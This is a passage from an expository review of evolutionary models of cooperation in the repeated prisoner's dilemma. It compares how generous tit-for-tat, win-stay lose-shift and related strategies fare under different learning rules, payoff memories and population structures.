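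mutant with mutant + 2 × mutant with resident > resident with mutant + 2 × resident with resident

where each term is the payoff of the player named first. Suppose the residents use GTFT with q = 1/2. For an ALLD mutant, the left side is 0 + 3 and the right side is −0.5 + 4, so selection does not favour it. But a mutant that defects against residents and cooperates with its own kind earns 2 in encounters with other mutants. This raises the left side to 5, and selection now favours the mutant. Against ALLD alone, a q of up to 4/7 would be safe. The limit of 2/7 protects against every possible strategy, including ones that may rarely arise.

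Small populations leave less room for forgiveness because lowering other players' payoffs gives a player a larger relative advantage. With only two players, the comparison depends entirely on their direct encounter, in which the less forgiving player earns more, so the condition allows no forgiveness.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations that could use any memory-one strategy, again with b = 3 and c = 1. Very small populations often adopted extortionate strategies, which ensure that a player earns more than the co-player unless both earn nothing. Generous strategies were nearly absent in these populations. Larger populations spent over a hundred times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Selection therefore favours these strategies, but they occupy such a tiny part of the strategy space that populations may still spend most of their time elsewhere.

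### Win-stay, lose-shift at low cost

The 1992 simulation included only reactive strategies. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund added mutation and let players also respond to their own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, did unexpectedly well.

Baek and colleagues later compared reactive and memory-one strategies under the same conditions, with and without random responses. A player without random responses always intends the same move in a given situation, either to cooperate or to defect, but can still make mistakes. The table shows which strategies did well when cooperation had a low cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b around 0.2).

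| | Without random responses | With random responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive strategies** | Mostly ALLD | ALLD-like and GTFT-like strategies |
| **Memory-one strategies** | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift and similar strategies |

Random responses help reactive players because these players have no other way to forgive only some defections. A reactive player that does not randomize must retaliate either every time, like TFT, or never, like ALLC. ALLC replaces TFT, and ALLD then replaces ALLC, so cooperation does not last. GTFT forgives some defections but not all, and can keep a population cooperative for a considerable time.

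Memory-one players can repair mistakes without random responses by using win-stay, lose-shift. This strategy also prevents the drift that undermines GTFT, in which unconditional cooperators (ALLC) accumulate and then attract defectors. With b = 5 and c = 1, two win-stay, lose-shift players earn close to 4 per round each. An ALLC mutant among them earns only about 1.5, because win-stay, lose-shift players exploit it after a mistake.

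In the model without random responses, with c/b = 0.2 and moderate selection, populations played win-stay, lose-shift 26 percent of the time and ALLD 11 percent. Strong selection raised the share of win-stay, lose-shift to almost 100 percent. Allowing random responses lowered cooperation somewhat. Selection only slightly opposes mutants that are very similar to win-stay, lose-shift, and some of these mutants are more vulnerable to ALLD. Many successful strategies also cooperated after mutual defection with a probability below 1, so they took longer to recover from mistakes.

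Under copying, GTFT does well among reactive strategies when the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit (c/b) is low, but win-stay, lose-shift does better if players can also take their own last move into account (memory-one strategies). Baek and colleagues found that, under weak selection, the most favoured reactive strategy resembles GTFT only if c/b is below about 0.25. Among memory-one strategies, a variant of win-stay, lose-shift is the most favoured up to a c/b of about 0.45.

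If only resistance to defectors mattered, this order would be reversed. GTFT with a small enough q resists ALLD whenever b exceeds c. Win-stay, lose-shift resists ALLD only if c/b is below one half, because a defector playing against it receives b every second round. Win-stay, lose-shift has the advantage because it also resists ALLC.

At higher costs, win-stay, lose-shift fails and random responses can help memory-one players too. Baek and colleagues found much more cooperation at intermediate costs when most mutants had probabilities close to 0 or 1 and mistakes were as rare as one in 10,000. The successful players almost always continued mutual cooperation but rarely tried to restart it after mutual defection. This gave defectors little to exploit, and because mistakes were so rare, the players seldom needed to restart cooperation.

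Stewart and Plotkin conclude that the best strategy depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available. They found a strategy that selection favours as a replacement for win-stay, lose-shift. Generous zero-determinant strategies also did better than win-stay, lose-shift in some of their simulations, especially when mutations were frequent.

### Noisy best replies instead of copying

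To see how much depends on copying itself, we can compare the replicator equation with a rule under which players choose directly from a fixed menu. Ochea (2012), in *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics*, studies such a rule for ALLD, TFT, GTFT, win-stay, lose-shift and ALLC. In each period, a strategy's share is proportional to

exp(β × the strategy's average payoff against the previous period's population)

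Players choose almost at random when β is low, but when it is very high, nearly all choose the strategy that would have earned the most in the previous period. A strategy's popularity therefore does not depend on how many players already use it, and an unused strategy can return immediately.

This makes it easier for a population to escape from defection. Suppose that everyone plays ALLD, with b = 2, c = 1 and a 1 percent error rate. A defector earns 0.01 per round and a TFT player would earn 0.0002. Under the replicator equation, TFT stays absent, and even a small group of TFT players would shrink. Under the logit rule with β = 100, about 27 percent of players switch to TFT in the next period because the payoff difference is so small. They meet each other often enough for TFT to do better than ALLD. If β were several times higher, too few players would switch and defection would persist.

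When the available strategies are ALLD, TFT and GTFT, the replicator equation leads to either GTFT or universal defection, depending on the starting mixture. Ochea finds that the logit rule leads only to GTFT when β is high, but at moderate β the three strategies rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

The table gives Ochea's results for this and other menus that include GTFT.

| Menu | Moderate β | High β |
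|---|---|---|
| **ALLD, TFT, GTFT** | Repeating cycle | GTFT |
| **ALLD, GTFT, ALLC** | Repeating cycle | ALLD |
| **ALLD, GTFT, win-stay, lose-shift** | Repeating cycle | Any one of the three, depending on the start |
| **ALLD, TFT, GTFT, ALLC** | Cycles or chaos | Endless cycle, without GTFT if b is low |
| **ALLD, TFT, GTFT, win-stay, lose-shift** | Cycles or chaos | GTFT if b ≤ 2c, otherwise GTFT or win-stay, lose-shift |

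The table omits menus with both win-stay, lose-shift and ALLC because the working paper's payoffs for that pair are inconsistent. Ochea correctly has win-stay, lose-shift cooperate with ALLC in half of all rounds when calculating its own payoff, but has it cooperate almost always when calculating ALLC's payoff. This makes ALLC look like a good reply to win-stay, lose-shift when it is a poor one. The working paper's claim that win-stay, lose-shift succeeds only where there are no unconditional cooperators therefore needs checking with corrected payoffs. The same claim appears in the abstract of the published article (2013).

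The menus with GTFT and ALLC do not have this problem, and the two rules give different results on them. With b = 3, c = 1, q = 0.3 and a 1 percent error rate, a GTFT player earns 1.94 per round among GTFT players, while an ALLC player earns 1.96. Among ALLC players, GTFT earns slightly more than ALLC. If these are the only two strategies, the replicator equation leads to a stable mixture with about 78 percent ALLC. Under the logit rule with a high β, nearly everyone switches to ALLC in one period and back to GTFT in the next.

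Defectors can invade in both outcomes, because they earn more than the other players once ALLC makes up about half of the population. GTFT therefore has the same weakness under both learning rules, but ALLC rises to that level gradually when players copy others and can reach it in a single period when they choose best replies.

Win-stay, lose-shift can also keep GTFT out under either rule. With b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.3, Ochea finds that GTFT prevails over it only if more than about 70 percent of players use GTFT at the start. Under the replicator equation, the threshold for the same payoffs is about 66 percent.

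## Copying on the strength of the last payoff

In the copying models so far, players compare average payoffs across the whole population. If players inherit their strategies, nobody has to calculate this average, because individuals that do better leave more offspring. But players who learn from each other need to know how a strategy performs over many rounds and against many opponents. Glynatsi and colleagues find this assumption curious, since the same players usually remember only one round when they play.

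They therefore compared two kinds of learners. Players with full payoff memory compare their payoffs averaged over every round they played against everyone else. Players with the shortest payoff memory compare only what each earned in the final round of their latest game. Both kinds copy a randomly chosen role model with a probability given by the Fermi function, and occasionally try a random reactive strategy instead.

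Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, and that a GTFT player has just earned 2 from mutual cooperation. The role model is a defector. If the defector's last co-player forgave, the defector earned 3, and the GTFT player switches to defection with probability 73 percent. If the last co-player retaliated, the defector earned 0, and the probability is 12 percent. Either way, the learner does not find out what defectors usually earn.

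Over many games, a strategy's final-round payoffs still have the same average as all its payoffs. A game ends after the first round with probability 1 − δ, after the second with probability δ(1 − δ), and so on, and the usual formula for a player's average payoff gives the rounds these same weights. Players who remember only one payoff therefore get unbiased but very noisy information, and all the differences between the two models come from this noise.

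### The limit with one remembered payoff

Glynatsi and colleagues test how much forgiveness is safe by placing a single defector in a large population of GTFT players. They call cooperation stochastically stable if the defector is more likely to copy a GTFT player than a GTFT player is to copy the defector. This test is narrower than Stewart and Plotkin's because it covers only one type of mutant and only the first step of an invasion.

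Suppose that selection is very strong, so that learners always copy a higher payoff and never a lower one. The GTFT players nearly always meet each other, so each of them last earned b − c. The defector last earned b if its co-player cooperated in the final round, and 0 otherwise. The co-player certainly cooperated if the final round was also the first, which has probability 1 − δ. In any later round, the co-player cooperated with probability q. The probability that the defector last earned b is therefore

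1 − δ + δq

In these cases the defector appears more successful than the GTFT players, and in all others it appears less successful. Cooperation is stable if the defector appears more successful less than half of the time, which means that

q < 1 − 1/(2δ)

With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a defector earns 1.65 per round on average, while GTFT players earn 2. Players who compare averages would reject defection. But the defector has a 55 percent chance of earning 3 in the final round, so players who compare last payoffs copy the defector more often than the defector copies them. Defection can therefore spread even though defectors earn less on average.

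The table compares this limit with the one for full payoff memory, 1 − c/(δb), again for δ = 0.9.

| b/c | Largest safe q, full payoff memory | Largest safe q, one remembered payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| **2** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **3** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| **10** | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The two limits are equal when c/b = 1/2, whatever the value of δ. If b is greater than 2c, the limit on forgiveness is lower for players who remember one payoff than for players with full memory. If b is less than 2c, it is higher. For example, with b = 1.5, c = 1 and q = 0.4, a defector earns 0.69 per round on average and GTFT players earn only 0.5, so players with full memory would switch to defection. But the defector earns nothing in 54 percent of final rounds, so players who look only at the final round tend to stay with GTFT.

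In very long games, the limit on generosity with one remembered payoff approaches one half but never exceeds it. If δ is below 1/2, so that games last fewer than two rounds on average, no GTFT strategy is safe, however large the benefit. Most final rounds are then also first rounds, in which even TFT players cooperate with a defector. With full memory and b = 10, by contrast, reciprocators can resist defectors as soon as δ exceeds 0.1.

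### Why the benefit and cost drop out

Under strong selection, learners respond only to which of two payoffs is higher, not to how much higher it is. A defector earns either b or 0, and the b − c that GTFT players earn always lies between the two. Raising b from 3 to 10 does not change this order, so players are no less likely to copy a defector who was lucky in the last round. With full memory, the same change raises the limit on forgiveness.

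The benefit and cost matter again when selection is weaker. In their supplement, Glynatsi and colleagues give the condition for any selection strength. For very long games and large populations it simplifies to

q < h(b − c)/(h(b − c) + h(c))

where h(d) is the probability of copying a player who earned d more, minus the probability of copying a player who earned d less. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, a defector who last earned 3 is ahead of the GTFT players by 1, and h(1) is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. A defector who last earned 0 is behind by 2, and h(2) is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The limit is therefore 0.76/(0.76 + 0.46), or 0.62.

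| Selection strength β | Limit for b = 3, c = 1 | Limit for b = 10, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to 0** | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| **0.1** | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| **1** | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| **10** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When β is close to 0, the probability of copying changes almost in proportion to the payoff difference. Lucky and unlucky rounds then cancel out, and the limit is the same as with full memory. As β grows, increasing an already large payoff difference has less effect, because the learner is already almost certain to copy the better player. Learners are then almost as likely to copy a defector who trails by 9 after a retaliation as one who trails by 5.

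Glynatsi and colleagues found the same insensitivity in the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma in which both players receive b if at least one of them cooperates. A lone cooperator loses c, and two cooperators lose c/2 each. With full memory, the limit on forgiveness rises to 1 − c/(2δb) because players now lose less when both cooperate. With one remembered payoff and strong selection, the limit stays at 1 − 1/(2δ) because the defector's payoffs are still b and 0, and the payoff from mutual cooperation still lies between them.

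### What happens in simulations

The limit shows whether established GTFT players can resist a defector. Glynatsi and colleagues used simulations to see how often populations reach cooperation. They simulated 100 players with c = 1, β = 1 and games averaging 1,000 rounds. Mutants appeared one at a time and came from anywhere in the square, as in Imhof and Nowak's model.

With full payoff memory, players cooperated 52 percent of the time when b = 3 and 98 percent when b = 10. When they remembered only the last payoff, those rates were 37 and 51 percent. Under both rules, populations went through the cycle of defection, TFT and growing forgiveness, and spent most of their time either near ALLD or along the right edge of the square. Cooperation rates differed because the phases lasted for different lengths of time under each rule.

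On the right edge, most strategies stayed within the predicted limits. With full memory, q was mostly below 1 − c/b, and with one remembered payoff, it was mostly below one half for both benefits. The second result supports the formula less strongly than it seems to, because the limits at β = 1 are 0.62 and 0.68 (see the table above), and players spread evenly between 0 and either limit would also be mostly below one half.

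For b = 10, Glynatsi and colleagues also measured how long a population keeps its strategy. They started 1,000 simulations from ALLD for each kind of memory and counted mutants until one took over. This took an average of 159 mutants with full memory and 798 with one remembered payoff. The successful mutants were typically close to TFT. When the simulations started from GTFT with q = 1/3, populations with full memory kept their strategy longer than those with one remembered payoff. More generous versions of GTFT usually replaced the original.

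An example with two TFT players among 98 defectors shows why defection is so hard to leave. With b = 10, the TFT players earn 9 per round with each other and almost nothing against defectors. One in 99 of each TFT player's games is with the other, so if players compare average payoffs, both have a small but constant advantage of about 0.09. At β = 1, the next change in the number of TFT players is then 9.4 percent more likely to be an increase than a decrease.

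If players compare last payoffs, a TFT player has usually just earned 0, like almost everyone else. A learner who compares two equal payoffs switches with probability one half. In one comparison out of 99, the TFT player has just earned 9, and the learner is almost certain to copy it. This happens so rarely that the number of TFT players is only 1.9 percent more likely to increase than to decrease.

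With b = 3, the corresponding figures are 1.9 percent for averages and 1.5 percent for last payoffs. Raising the benefit from 3 to 10 therefore makes it much easier for TFT players to spread if everyone compares averages, but hardly any easier if everyone compares last payoffs. This fits another simulation result, that cooperation stayed at about 50 percent for all benefits from 5 upwards with one remembered payoff but kept rising with full memory.

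Cooperative populations also collapse sooner, because defectors can invade after less drift in forgiveness. With b = 10 and full memory, forgiveness (q) can drift up to 0.9 before a defector has an advantage. When players remember only one payoff, a defector gains the advantage at a much lower q.

Stronger selection has opposite effects in the two models. Glynatsi and colleagues found similar cooperation rates for both kinds of memory when β was far below 1. As β rose, cooperation increased among players with full memory, because they became better at telling which strategy was more profitable. Cooperation fell among players who remembered only one payoff, because they became more likely to copy whoever was luckier in the last round.

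Glynatsi and colleagues repeated the simulations with memory-one strategies to check whether these results depend on reactive strategies. Full memory again led to more cooperation, especially with strong selection or high benefits. When players remembered only one payoff, cooperation stopped rising once b reached about 4. When b = 3, the strategies that lasted longest under either kind of memory were close to win-stay, lose-shift. They continued mutual cooperation, kept defecting after exploiting the co-player, and cooperated more than half the time after mutual defection.

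### Remembering a second payoff

Remembering two payoffs instead of one removes much of the noise. Glynatsi and colleagues considered players who compare the average of two payoffs, either from the last rounds of two games with different co-players or from the last two rounds of one game.

In a very long game, a GTFT player forgives a defector with probability q in each round, so the defector's two payoffs have three possible averages.

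| Defector's last two payoffs | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **b and b** | b | q² |
| **b and 0, in either order** | b/2 | 2q(1 − q) |
| **0 and 0** | 0 | (1 − q)² |

The GTFT players again earned b − c. If b is greater than 2c, then b/2 is less than b − c, and the defector appears more successful only if both co-players, or the same co-player twice, forgave. Under strong selection, cooperation is stable if this happens less than half of the time:

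q² < 1/2, or q < 0.71

With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector who was forgiven once in two rounds averages 1.5 and so appears less successful than a GTFT player who averages 2. If players remembered only the last payoff, the same defector would appear more successful half of the time.

If b is less than 2c, one lucky round puts the defector ahead. Cooperation is then stable only if the defector was unlucky both times in more than half of all comparisons, so (1 − q)² must exceed 1/2 and q must be below 0.29. A second payoff therefore raises the limit on forgiveness when b is above 2c and lowers it when b is below 2c. When b equals 2c, a defector with one lucky round ties with the GTFT players, and the limit remains one half.

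In shorter games, the source of the second payoff makes some difference. With δ = 0.9 and b above 2c, the formulas in the supplement give a limit of 0.67 if the two payoffs come from the last rounds of two games, and 0.69 if they come from the last two rounds of one game. The last rounds of two separate games can both be first rounds, in which the defector is sure to receive b, whereas at most one of two successive rounds in the same game can be a first round.

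Remembering more payoffs can raise or lower the limit. In very long games with b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.71 for two remembered payoffs but 0.67 for full memory. With b = 10, a defector stays ahead only if every remembered payoff was lucky, even when learners remember three or four. The limit then rises to 0.79 for three payoffs and 0.84 for four, approaching 0.90 for full memory.

If players compare their average payoffs from an entire game with one co-player, the limit is the same as with full memory, 1 − c/(δb). In a large population, almost everyone's latest co-player was a GTFT player, so one game is typical of the rest. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate this limit from the game's expected payoff, which leaves out a player's luck in a particular short game.

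The next table shows how often players cooperated in the simulations with each kind of memory.

| Payoffs that players compare | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Last round of one game** | 36.9% | 51.1% |
| **Last two rounds of one game** | 49.0% | 85.4% |
| **Last rounds of two games** | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| **Last two rounds of two games** | 49.9% | 90.6% |
| **Average of one game** | 51.1% | 96.1% |
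| **Average of all games** | 52.2% | 97.6% |

Remembering a second payoff closes about four fifths of the gap between the shortest memory and full memory when b = 3, and about three quarters when b = 10. Whether that payoff comes from the same co-player or another one makes little difference. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that two or three remembered outcomes are enough to sustain cooperation, and that models with average payoffs are a useful approximation for players with limited memory.

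This is clearly right for the low benefit, but for the high benefit it depends on the purpose. Players who remember two payoffs defect about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for players with full memory, so a model based on averages would predict far too little defection.

### Rare mutations and small populations

The main simulations assume rare mutations, but Glynatsi and colleagues also ran the model with b = 10 and a range of higher mutation rates. Full memory led to more cooperation at almost every rate. The difference disappeared only when nearly all strategy changes were random, and cooperation was then close to one half with or without full memory.

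These runs still had only 100 players. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 or more, in which each player played only two games on average before comparing payoffs. Mutations were frequent and favoured strategies with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Cooperation remained high even when the cost was 99.7 percent of the benefit.

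Nowak explains that population size matters because it affects how long cooperation lasts. Frequent mutations shorten the defecting phase in populations of any size, because strategies similar to TFT appear more often. In a population of 100, frequent mutations also shorten the cooperative phase, but in a population of 1,000 they maintain a variety of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC.

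Letting players in Nowak's model choose 100 partners instead of one made no visible difference to the results. But even one partner provided a lot of payoff information, because each payoff was the average of an infinitely long game. This corresponds to the second-to-last row of the table above, where cooperation was almost as common as with full memory. In both studies, then, a few partners are enough if players can judge whole games. Neither study tests whether a large population with frequent mutations could also overcome the noise of a single remembered round.

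### Copying a strategy nobody can see

Learners in these models know little about payoffs, yet when they copy a role model they adopt its exact values of p and q. Glynatsi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because real players see only moves and must infer the strategy from them. Players who remember few payoffs probably also remember few moves, which makes the inference harder.

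Forgiveness is especially hard to infer. When everyone cooperates, TFT, GTFT and ALLC players all behave the same way, so a learner cannot observe q. Even if a role model with q = 1/3 faces ten defections, the share it forgives will typically differ from one third by about 0.15. Copying would then introduce errors in q that are large compared with the gap between 0.44 and 0.63, the two limits for b = 3 and δ = 0.9. These errors would act much like frequent small mutations and could carry a population past its limit sooner.

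People may not compare payoffs at all. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites recent experiments in which people often based their decisions on others' actions rather than their earnings. It attributes this to the fact that we usually see other people's actions but not necessarily their rewards. If so, a shorter payoff memory makes the model more realistic in one respect, but its assumption that people copy based on payoffs is still open to doubt.

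### Mistakes

Players in these simulations never make a move by mistake. Some may have a p slightly below 1, but two GTFT players with p = 1 never defect against each other. Each is certain to have earned b − c, so forgiveness brings them no benefit.

We can calculate how mistakes would affect players who remember only one payoff. Over a very long game, the final moves of two reactive players are independent, so if each cooperates at rate x, both cooperate in the final round with probability x². The table shows how often a defector appears more successful than a reciprocator under strong selection, counting ties as half. The values of q include mistakes, and the defector makes none.

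| q | Reciprocators with p = 1 | Reciprocators with p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1% | 38% |
| **0.05** | 5% | 19% |
| **0.10** | 10% | 17% |
| **1/3** | 33% | 35% |
| **0.50** | 50% | 50% |

The upper limit on forgiveness barely changes, falling from 0.50 to 0.495. But near TFT, mistakes make defection look far more attractive. Two TFT players who make mistakes cooperate only half the time, so a player's last payoff is often 0 or −c, and a defector who earned 0 looks no worse. A reciprocator who forgives about one defection in ten is much better protected, because it ends most runs of retaliation quickly and still rarely cooperates with a defector.

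When players make mistakes, a short payoff memory therefore favours a small amount of forgiveness but sets an upper limit on it. These percentages apply to a single defector among identical reciprocators. Finding out how often a population would reach such a strategy would require new simulations with mistakes.

### Costly memory and mixed populations

Glynatsi and colleagues fix the length of payoff memory in advance, but suggest that it could evolve together with the players' strategies, since a longer memory improves decisions but may require more mental effort. In their simulations with b = 3, going from one remembered payoff to two raises cooperation by about 12 percentage points, and remembering everything adds only about 3 more. Even a little extra mental effort could therefore outweigh the benefit of remembering everything. However, a single player may gain more or less from a better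 memory than the population does, and the simulations measure only the population's cooperation.

They also assume that a player is equally likely to meet, and to copy, anyone else in the population. In a more structured population, a player's last co-player and its next role model are likely to belong to the same small group, and may well be the same individual. Glynatsi and colleagues call for a similar analysis of such populations, where cooperation can often spread even without reciprocity.

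## Copying only from neighbours

The philosopher Patrick Grim placed players on a grid, where they play and copy only their neighbours. He described the model in *The greater generosity of the spatialized prisoner's dilemma* (1995) and more fully in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). Grim concluded that the best strategy on the grid forgives two thirds of defections, twice as many as the winner in a mixed population, where everyone meets and copies everyone else, with the same payoffs. He based the two-thirds figure on tests of which strategies can resist small groups of invaders. In the simulations themselves, populations settled at somewhat lower levels of forgiveness.

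### Three sets of simulations

The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each with one player. Grim used 121 reactive strategies, with p and q at intervals of 0.1 and the extremes set to 0.01 and 0.99. Neighbours play infinitely long games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player then compares its total payoff with its neighbours' totals and, if any of theirs is higher, copies the most successful neighbour. This rule is deterministic except when neighbours tie.

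Grim ran three sets of simulations, which differed in how strategies entered the grid. The winning strategies had p = 0.99.

| How strategies entered | Forgiveness (q) of the usual winner |
|---|---|
| **All 121 at the start, placed at random** | 0.1, sometimes 0.2 |
| **Eight at a time, with a random replacement whenever one died out** | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| **A cluster of six players with a random strategy in every generation** | 0.5 or 0.6 |

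Grim attributes the first result, which seems to contradict the claim that a grid favours forgiveness, to the small size of the grid. Each strategy starts with only about 83 players, and many disappear within a few generations. When he ran the same strategies in a mixed population, the eventual winner, with q = 0.3, first shrank to less than a trillionth of its original share. A strategy can recover from so small a share under the replicator equation, but on a grid of 10,000 cells it would already have died out.

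The other two sets of simulations gave strategies more chances to enter. In the examples Grim shows, the winner held between 86 and 90 percent of the cells, and small remnants of other strategies survived but could not spread. The results for the second set stayed the same when he started with 16 strategies or made mistakes much rarer.

On the grid, forgiving strategies also won directly, without near-TFT players having to remove the defectors first.

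### How a cluster of forgiving players grows

To see why neighbours matter, suppose that each player has eight neighbours and defects by mistake after one cooperation in a thousand. Some players forgive one third of defections and others forgive half. The table shows how many points the player in each row loses to mistakes per thousand rounds, compared with earning 3 points in every round.

| | Against q = 1/3 | Against q = 1/2 |
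|---|---|---|
| **Player with q = 1/3** | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| **Player with q = 1/2** | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A more forgiving player never does better than a less forgiving one against the same opponent, so it has no advantage in a mixed population where everyone faces the same opponents. Two forgiving players lose less with each other than two less forgiving ones do, but this helps them only if they meet often enough.

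A single player with q = 1/2 on a grid of players with q = 1/3 does not. It loses 24 points over its eight games, while each of its neighbours loses 22.75, so it copies one of them. But in a square block of four, every forgiving player has three neighbours of its own kind and five of the other:

3 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 21 points lost

The most successful players just outside the block touch two of its members and lose

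6 × 3 + 2 × 1.75 = 21.5 points

All the players around the block therefore copy the more forgiving strategy, and the block grows from four players to sixteen and then keeps growing. This agrees with Grim's finding that clusters of as few as four players with q = 1/2 can take over a grid of players with q = 1/3.

The advantage is tiny, however. In the example, totals of nearly 24,000 differ by only half a point, and Grim's own test used mistakes ten thousand times rarer. His players always notice this difference because they know their neighbours' exact long-run payoffs and always copy the best. With a short payoff memory or weaker selection, chance could easily hide it. Grim's result therefore depends on precise copying as well as on the grid.

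### How defectors run out of victims

More forgiveness also makes players easier to exploit, yet defectors do not take over. If everyone else has q = 0.6 and nobody makes mistakes, a lone defector earns 3.4 from each of its eight neighbours, or 27.2 in total, while players far from the defector earn 24. All eight neighbours therefore copy the defector.

The nine defectors now mostly play each other. The one in the centre earns only 8, and those at the corners earn

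3 × 1 + 5 × 3.4 = 20

The forgiving players around the block do not switch, because each has a neighbour further out that earns 24. Each corner defector switches back, because it touches a forgiving player that earns 21.4. This leaves five defectors, then one, and the cycle starts again. Grim shows the same kind of cycle for a near-defector among players with q = 0.6.

With q above 2/3, the corner defectors no longer switch back, so the block of nine remains. With q above 0.8, the block keeps spreading from its corners. If all the invaders were defectors, the population could therefore be more forgiving than Grim's limit allows. But Grim also tested invaders that cooperate some of the time, which do better with each other and can be harder to contain.

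Grim distinguishes between an invader that spreads a little and one that takes over the grid. A lone invader plays only residents, just like a rare mutant in a mixed population, so Molander's limit of one third on generosity applies to preventing any spread. The limit rises to about two thirds if the aim is only to prevent a takeover, even by small clusters of invaders.

That second limit comes from a computer survey, not a proof. Grim tried clusters of up to 16 players in several shapes and checked whether the invasion reached a set border. He also let only a random quarter or half of the players update at a time. This disturbed the precise patterns, but forgiving strategies still seemed to do better. He tested only one set of payoffs, so two thirds is not a general limit for grids.

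### Separating whom players meet from whom they copy

Grim's grid makes both playing and copying local. A later study by Grim, Wardach and Beltrani, *Location, Location, Location* (2006), kept playing local and changed only the copying. It used the eight reactive strategies that involve no chance, counting different opening moves separately. Players again played their eight neighbours, this time in games of 200 rounds.

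With global copying, a random 5 percent of cells adopted the strategy of the most successful player on the whole grid, and ALLD took over completely. With local copying, players copied their most successful neighbour. ALLD spread at first, but TFT eventually took over the grid.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. A defector surrounded by eight unconditional cooperators earns 40 per round, while a TFT player can earn at most 24. Global copying can spread this defector's strategy to distant cells, where there are new players to exploit. If players copy only their neighbours, the strategy spreads only to adjacent cells, and the players there soon defect against each other.

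This experiment shows that playing only against neighbours is not enough to sustain cooperation. It does not measure forgiveness, since each strategy either always forgives or never does. It also leaves out the reverse case, in which players meet everyone but copy only neighbours. The global rule updates only a few cells at a time, so the two copying rules differ in more than distance. But TFT still won when Grim and colleagues let just 1 percent of cells update under the local rule.

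In studies of one-shot games, theorists have given players one network of neighbours to play with and another to copy from. Cooperation evolves most easily when the two networks are the same. This result also concerns the amount of cooperation rather than generosity, because players cannot forgive in a game with one round.

### A limit on forgiveness for many population structures

Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2013), in *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure*, studied forgiveness itself. They considered populations in which mutations are rare and change a strategy only slightly. In such populations, one number, the structure coefficient σ, is enough to determine which way selection pushes a strategy. It combines the effects of whom players meet and how strategies spread. Strategy X has an advantage over Y if

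σ × (X with X) + (X with Y) > (Y with X) + σ × (Y with Y)

where each term is the payoff of the strategy named first. In a large mixed population, σ is 1. A higher σ gives more weight to how well players do with their own kind, which is what helped the forgiving cluster on Grim's grid.

For reactive strategies in a very long donation game, Allen and colleagues find that GTFT is stable if

q < 2σ(b − c)/(σ(b − c) + b + c)

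At σ = 1, the limit on generosity is Molander's 1 − c/b. The limit rises with σ, and once σ reaches (b + c)/(b − c), even ALLC is stable.

The value of σ depends on how strategies spread, even if players always meet the same neighbours. Under death–birth updating, a random player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, favouring neighbours that earn more. In a large network where everyone has k neighbours and all positions are equivalent, σ is then (k + 1)/(k − 1). Under birth–death updating, a successful player from anywhere in the population passes its strategy to a random neighbour. Here σ is 1 because, as Allen and colleagues explain, competition for space cancels the benefit of clustering.

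| Population | Largest stable q, b = 1.5 and c = 1 | Largest stable q, b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixed, or network with birth–death updating** | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **Eight neighbours, death–birth updating** | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| **Four neighbours, death–birth updating** | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| **Three neighbours, death–birth updating** | 0.57 | 1 |

Having neighbours therefore raises the limit on forgiveness only if strategies also spread in a suitable way. These limits cover only mutants that differ slightly from the residents, so they are less strict than a test against every possible invader. They also do not apply directly to Grim's grid, because Allen and colleagues assume that small changes in payoffs cause small changes in the chance of copying. When players always copy their best neighbour, a tiny change in payoffs can reverse the decision.

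Structure also affects whether players reach a forgiving strategy. If mutations in p and q are independent and equally large, populations move along circles around TFT's corner of the square. The circles are the same for every σ, but σ determines the direction of movement. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation increases only if responsiveness r exceeds a threshold, which four neighbours and death–birth updating lower from 1/3 to 1/11.

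If a mixed population starts at (0.7, 0.5), where r is 0.2, selection moves it to about (0.42, 0.09), where players cooperate in only 14 percent of rounds. With four neighbours, a population that starts at the same point moves the other way along the same circle and reaches GTFT with q = 0.58. When a starting point leads to cooperation under both structures, the final q is the same in both. Structure therefore increases forgiveness by letting more populations reach the cooperative edge, including some that start very forgiving.

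### Copying within and between groups

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models players who meet only members of their own group. They usually copy strategies from within the group but occasionally copy someone from another group. The model includes only the 16 memory-one strategies without random responses, so it measures how often players cooperate, not how much they forgive.

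Murase and colleagues compared one mixed population of 120 players with 60 groups of two, setting c = 1. The groups cooperated more than the mixed population when the benefit b was 1.5, less when it was 3, and equally when it was very large. The pattern was similar when mutations were about as frequent as copying between groups.

Groups help when benefits are low because TFT can spread more easily among defectors. A TFT player and a defector in a group of two earn almost the same, so each strategy has an even chance of taking over the group. A pair of TFT players earns more than a pair of defectors, so other groups copy them. A single TFT player replaces a whole population of defectors with a probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.18 in the mixed population.

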